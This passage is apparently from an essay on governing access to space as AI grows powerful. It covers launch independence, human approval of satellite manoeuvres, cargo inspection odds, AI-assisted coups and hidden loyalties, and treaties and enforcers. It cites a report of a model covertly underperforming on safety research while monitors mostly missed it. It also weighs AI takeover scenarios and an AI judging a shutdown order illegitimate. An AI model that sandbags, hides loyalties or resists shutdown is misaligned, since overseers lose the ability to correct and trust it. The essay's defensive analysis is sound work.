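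Other countries need their own rockets, because competition among American launch companies can't protect them from a decision by the American government. European governments have agreed to subsidise Ariane 6 by up to €340 million a year. That is a lot for a handful of launches, but a small price for protection against the sort of refusal that the makers of the Symphonie satellite met in 1968. Ariane 6 offers no protection against force, since it has only one launch pad.

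Governments could also require a dominant launch company to serve everyone on equal terms. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis to admit their rivals on reasonable terms. A similar duty would stop SpaceX from turning away a competitor's satellites. It would help less if SpaceX had no room or had retired the rocket the customer needed.

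Marcuzzi and Terzi want the government to write conditions on competition and access to data into its launch contracts. They also propose public representatives on company boards and small public shareholdings, citing the American government's stake in Intel. That stake is a poor model, because Washington took about 10% of Intel in 2025 without a board seat or any right to information. A public director with full access to information could at least find out how much control a company had given its AI. But a government with influence over a dominant launch company can more easily use that company against other countries. Marcuzzi and Terzi want the United States to work with its Artemis allies so that the group doesn't come to rely on one provider.

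### Keeping people in command

People could keep the final say over launches by requiring two people from different organisations to approve each one. This would hardly slow launches down, because the world makes about 300 orbital launches a year and crews spend days preparing each one. A person may react too slowly to destroy a stray rocket, so Falcon 9's automatic system is probably safer than an officer with a switch. People still need authority over that system's limits, which one team could write and another could check on computers that the company's ordinary network can't reach.

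Nobody could approve every manoeuvre of a large satellite network, but an operator could let software move single satellites freely and require a person's consent before it moves, say, 50 in a coordinated way. This safeguard usually fails through habit, because someone who has approved a thousand sensible requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

Better security for ground systems would make break-ins harder and recovery faster. Operators could authenticate every command and keep backup stations that share no software with the main ones. If new rules covered only new satellites, they would take effect slowly. An operator that replaces its fleet evenly over 15 years would take seven and a half years to replace half its satellites, while one that does so over five years would take two and a half. None of these measures would help if the owner had put the AI in charge.

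Backup clocks help protect access to space indirectly, by reducing the concessions an AI could extract if it interfered with GPS. A government whose phone networks can run for months without satellite timing has less reason to give up its launches to get the signal back. Caesium clocks cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so phone companies would probably put a few at central sites and send the time to their masts by cable.

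Shared tracking makes secret preparations harder. The Space Force has chosen six commercial tracking firms for a reserve it can call on (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*). Independent sensors also protect against false data, because an AI that controlled one catalogue could not delete an object from the others. However, tracking has a serious limit, since it shows an object's location but not its purpose.

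Inspectors could find that out before launch. Forethought suggests international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Launch companies and insurers already examine cargo, mainly to prevent accidents, but Fin Moorhouse guesses that hiding a destructive device would still be too easy. If inspectors open a randomly chosen fraction p of all flights, their chance of catching a scheme that needs k flights is

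1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Scheme | Flights | Chance of catching it if inspectors open 5% of flights | If they open 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending one self-copying craft | 1 | 5% | 30% |
| Putting 1,200 interceptors in orbit | 9 | 37% | 96% |
| Blocking rockets with debris, at the low end | 80 | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Spot checks would therefore be enough against a debris blockade, but inspectors would have to open everything to stop a single probe. The results in the table also depend on inspectors recognising what they see. Thousands of tonnes of pellets are easy to recognise, but an interceptor is much harder because it can look like an ordinary satellite. Companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and armed forces about exposing their spy satellites. Inspections also last only as long as the host allows them. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon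 in 2006.

### AI that won't help close space

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to institutions. Somebody could build secret loyalties into a system that others trust. Or a few people could have sole access to an AI with exceptional skill in strategy, hacking or weapons design. A company that builds both rockets and AI could face all three.

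The philosopher William MacAskill summarises proposed countermeasures to AI-assisted coups in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. Developers would train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, test it thoroughly, and limit even senior executives' access to it. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, under the oversight of more than one branch of government.

Keeping space open would require more of an AI than following the law. Space law allows conventional interceptors in orbit, so a law-abiding AI could build a blockade and object only when someone told it to fire. Developers would need a broader rule, perhaps that an AI must not help a few people gain power that nobody could later take back. Armed forces would find such an AI less useful and would probably ask for a version without the rule. Teaching an AI to judge its owner's orders is also dangerous,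 because it might decide that an order to shut down was illegitimate. A safer design would let the AI decline to act on an order but not resist its owner.

Hidden loyalties are hard to find by testing an AI's responses alone. If an AI obeyed a secret phrase that turned up in one of every billion random tests, a million tests would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. Studying the model's internals and training data works better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only chat with it failed.

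More capable models may be harder to audit. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research, and that its monitors mostly missed this. This is good evidence that developers can overlook a change in what a model will do, although the change in this case was not a secret loyalty.

Outside assessors need similar access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, had access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements OpenAI made in November with METR and three other organisations, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Assessors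 like these might notice if executives asked for an AI that would obey only them. The assessors could warn the public but couldn't stop the work, and they depend on the companies for access. They would be especially useful at a company with its own rockets.

Using several suppliers limits the damage that one compromised system can do. For example, a regulator could require that one developer's AI steer a satellite network and another's check its commands. This would cost money and reduce performance somewhat. It also depends on the two systems not sharing flaws, which is hard to guarantee when developers use similar data and methods.

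### Deals to make before anyone is ahead

If governments limited the number of interceptors in orbit, any limit high enough for a useful missile shield would also allow a launch blockade. Even the smallest shield, with about 400 interceptors, would let its owner stop several orbital rockets at a time. To prevent a blockade, governments would have to ban orbital interceptors entirely, which would require the United States to give up a central part of Golden Dome.

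Forethought thinks that better-enforced controls on anti-satellite missiles would perhaps do the most to reduce the threat of someone deliberately creating debris. But these missiles are also probably the best means of breaking an orbital blockade. A ban on destructive tests, like the one the United States adopted for its own missiles in 2022, avoids most of the debris while leaving countries some ability to fight back.

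In the Forethought essay, MacAskill also proposes delaying large-scale mining and settlement until people have had time to decide how to share space and its resources. Countries could ban certain uses of resources, limit the quantities used, or require other countries' approval. The restrictions might begin only when an agreed condition is met, for instance when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They would not limit anyone until then, which should make them easier to accept.

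The condition would need careful wording. Common estimates put the space economy above $600 billion a year, already about half a percent of world output, but they include things like satellite television and navigation devices. Industry beyond Earth orbit is still close to zero. If that industry reached 1% of Earth's economy and was doubling every month, it would match Earth's economy in less than seven months, so governments would have to agree on the rules and train inspectors beforehand.

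MacAskill suggests that new space laws should also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, unless its purpose is scientific. This rule would meet little opposition today because few people expect it to matter soon. The scientific exception is a weak point, since a self-copying probe might look like a scientific one from the outside.

Agreements could also expire unless their members renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat in 1964 started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks this helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. During the interim years, however, the United States used Intelsat's interests as a reason to restrict Symphonie, so a temporary agreement can still serve its strongest member well. A 20-year term might be far too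 long for a space industry that could take Mercury apart in four years. MacAskill therefore mentions that a law could instead lapse after computers have done a certain amount of work.

Countries might accept limits more readily if they were sure of a share. MacAskill argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options give the same share on average, so the argument relies on extra resources mattering less to those who already have plenty. Suppose the whole pie is a billion times what a country has now, the loser keeps what it has, and every tenfold increase is worth one point. An 80% chance of the whole pie is then worth 7.2 points, while a guaranteed 80% is worth 8.9 and a guaranteed 2% is worth 7.3. A country with these preferences should accept even the guaranteed 2% over the gamble, but an AI that valued each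 additional star equally would prefer the gamble to such a small share.

An agreement to share access to space is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead, as with the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. Holding the winner to the agreement is harder. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies sign binding promises to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Courts could enforce such a promise only while they still had power over the company.

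### Who would enforce a pause?

Governments could hold their own companies to a pause by refusing them licences. Between countries, MacAskill hopes that each side would keep to the limits for as long as the other did. For that to work, inspectors would have to detect cheating faster than the machines in a secret space industry could copy themselves. If the industry doubled every month, finding it after one month instead of six would cut the cheat's lead from 64-fold to twofold.

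An agency that only inspects and reports can't shut anybody out of space, but it also can't stop a craft that has already left. An agency with interceptors could stop the craft, but it would have the power that the pause ought to deny to everyone. If an AI ran that agency, the members would be trusting the AI never to reinterpret its instructions.

Governments could divide the agency's power, so that one body inspects cargo, another rules on violations and several states each control part of the force. This makes the power harder to seize but slower to use, which is a problem because a rocket reaches orbit in nine minutes. Governments could also make the enforcer rely on member states to replace its interceptors as air resistance brings them down from orbit. If the states stopped supplying replacements, the enforcer would gradually lose its weapons. The treaty would have to forbid the enforcer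 from having its own factories, on Earth or beyond it. Even then, the enforcer could use its remaining interceptors to threaten the suppliers.

Whether to arm an enforcer depends on whether the greater danger is an escaped self-copying probe or an enforcer that permanently blocks access to space. For the next few decades, the enforcer is probably the greater danger, because nobody can yet build a self-copying probe, while several companies are already developing interceptors. An unarmed inspectorate with an expiry date, backed by national licences, seems the better choice for now, although it would fail to stop some violators.

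### Would rules made now survive superintelligence?

Some people who expect superintelligence soon think that working on space governance beforehand is a waste of effort. They argue that if the new systems are safe and do what people want, they will be far better at law and diplomacy than any human and can help renegotiate any bad arrangement. If the systems aren't safe, no treaty will constrain them. Early advantages in space might become permanent, but so might dictatorships and advantages in wealth or military power. On this view, it makes more sense to prevent any arrangement from becoming permanent than to try to perfect every institution within ten years.

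This is a strong argument against writing detailed mining codes now, but it doesn't address the case in which several governments each have an obedient superintelligence. Even if these systems were brilliant negotiators, their governments could still want different things, and each system might advise its government to hold on to whatever it already had. Unlike most of what is unequally distributed today, nearly everything in space is unclaimed, so it can be shared in advance without taking anything away from anyone, which would no longer be true once it had been claimed.

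There is historical evidence for both sides. Written rules are fragile, but physical settlements and vetoes can last a very long time. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide newly discovered lands between them, and England, France and the Netherlands ignored the agreement once they had the ships. But Brazilians still speak Portuguese, because Portugal settled its side of the line. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept their vetoes for about 80 years, despite enormous changes in the balance of power, because nobody can remove a veto without its holder's consent.

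Whoever has rockets today would have the most influence over early rules, and a bad rule could last as long as a good one. This is the best reason for expiry dates. MacAskill has modest hopes for early work: that public discussion will give countries a starting point when they do negotiate, and that norms for small uses of space will still make sense for large ones. Governments don't currently take the subject seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely.

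If Jordan Stone's rough estimate of a 70% chance that the contest will be settled on Earth is right, rules for space can make a difference in at most the other 30% of cases. That favours putting much more effort into making AI safe than into space law. Space law still deserves some effort, since adding a clause to a treaty that diplomats are already drafting takes very little work.

### What would still help once an AI was dominant

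| Safeguard | When it must be in place | Use against an AI that already rules the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent launchers | Begun at least ten years before a refusal | None, as the AI would control the pads |
| Human approval and secure ground stations | Before operators depend on an AI | None |
| Inspection and tracking | Before anyone can launch heavy rockets every few days | Warning, but no means to act on it |
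| Ban on orbital interceptors | Before the first few dozen are in orbit | None |
| Agreement to share resources | Before anyone is clearly ahead | Only if the AI chooses to honour it |
| Training and testing of AI | Before the AI is too capable to correct | Possibly decisive |
| Self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth | Before the AI can stop them | Some, until the AI reaches them |

Once an AI had conquered the Earth, almost no safeguard would matter except the AI's own goals. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that an AI with some concern for humanity might take over without violence and let people keep a flourishing society on Earth, while it controlled the resources outside the solar system. Developers who want people to have more than that would have to train AI to value people's freedom and their share of the future, as well as their survival.

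Settlements beyond Earth are the one physical safeguard that might outlast a conquest, and a pause on settlement would stop people from building them. For a long time, though, they would be a poor refuge. A colony that needed chips or medicines from Earth would depend on the AI as much as everyone else does, and a superintelligence could probably reach any part of the solar system within a few years.

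People would have much more leverage over an AI that dominated space but not the Earth. Companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and MacAskill expects this to give those countries real bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They could withhold chips from an industry in orbit that was shutting others out, but they would have to recognise the danger and agree to act while the AI still depended on their chips.
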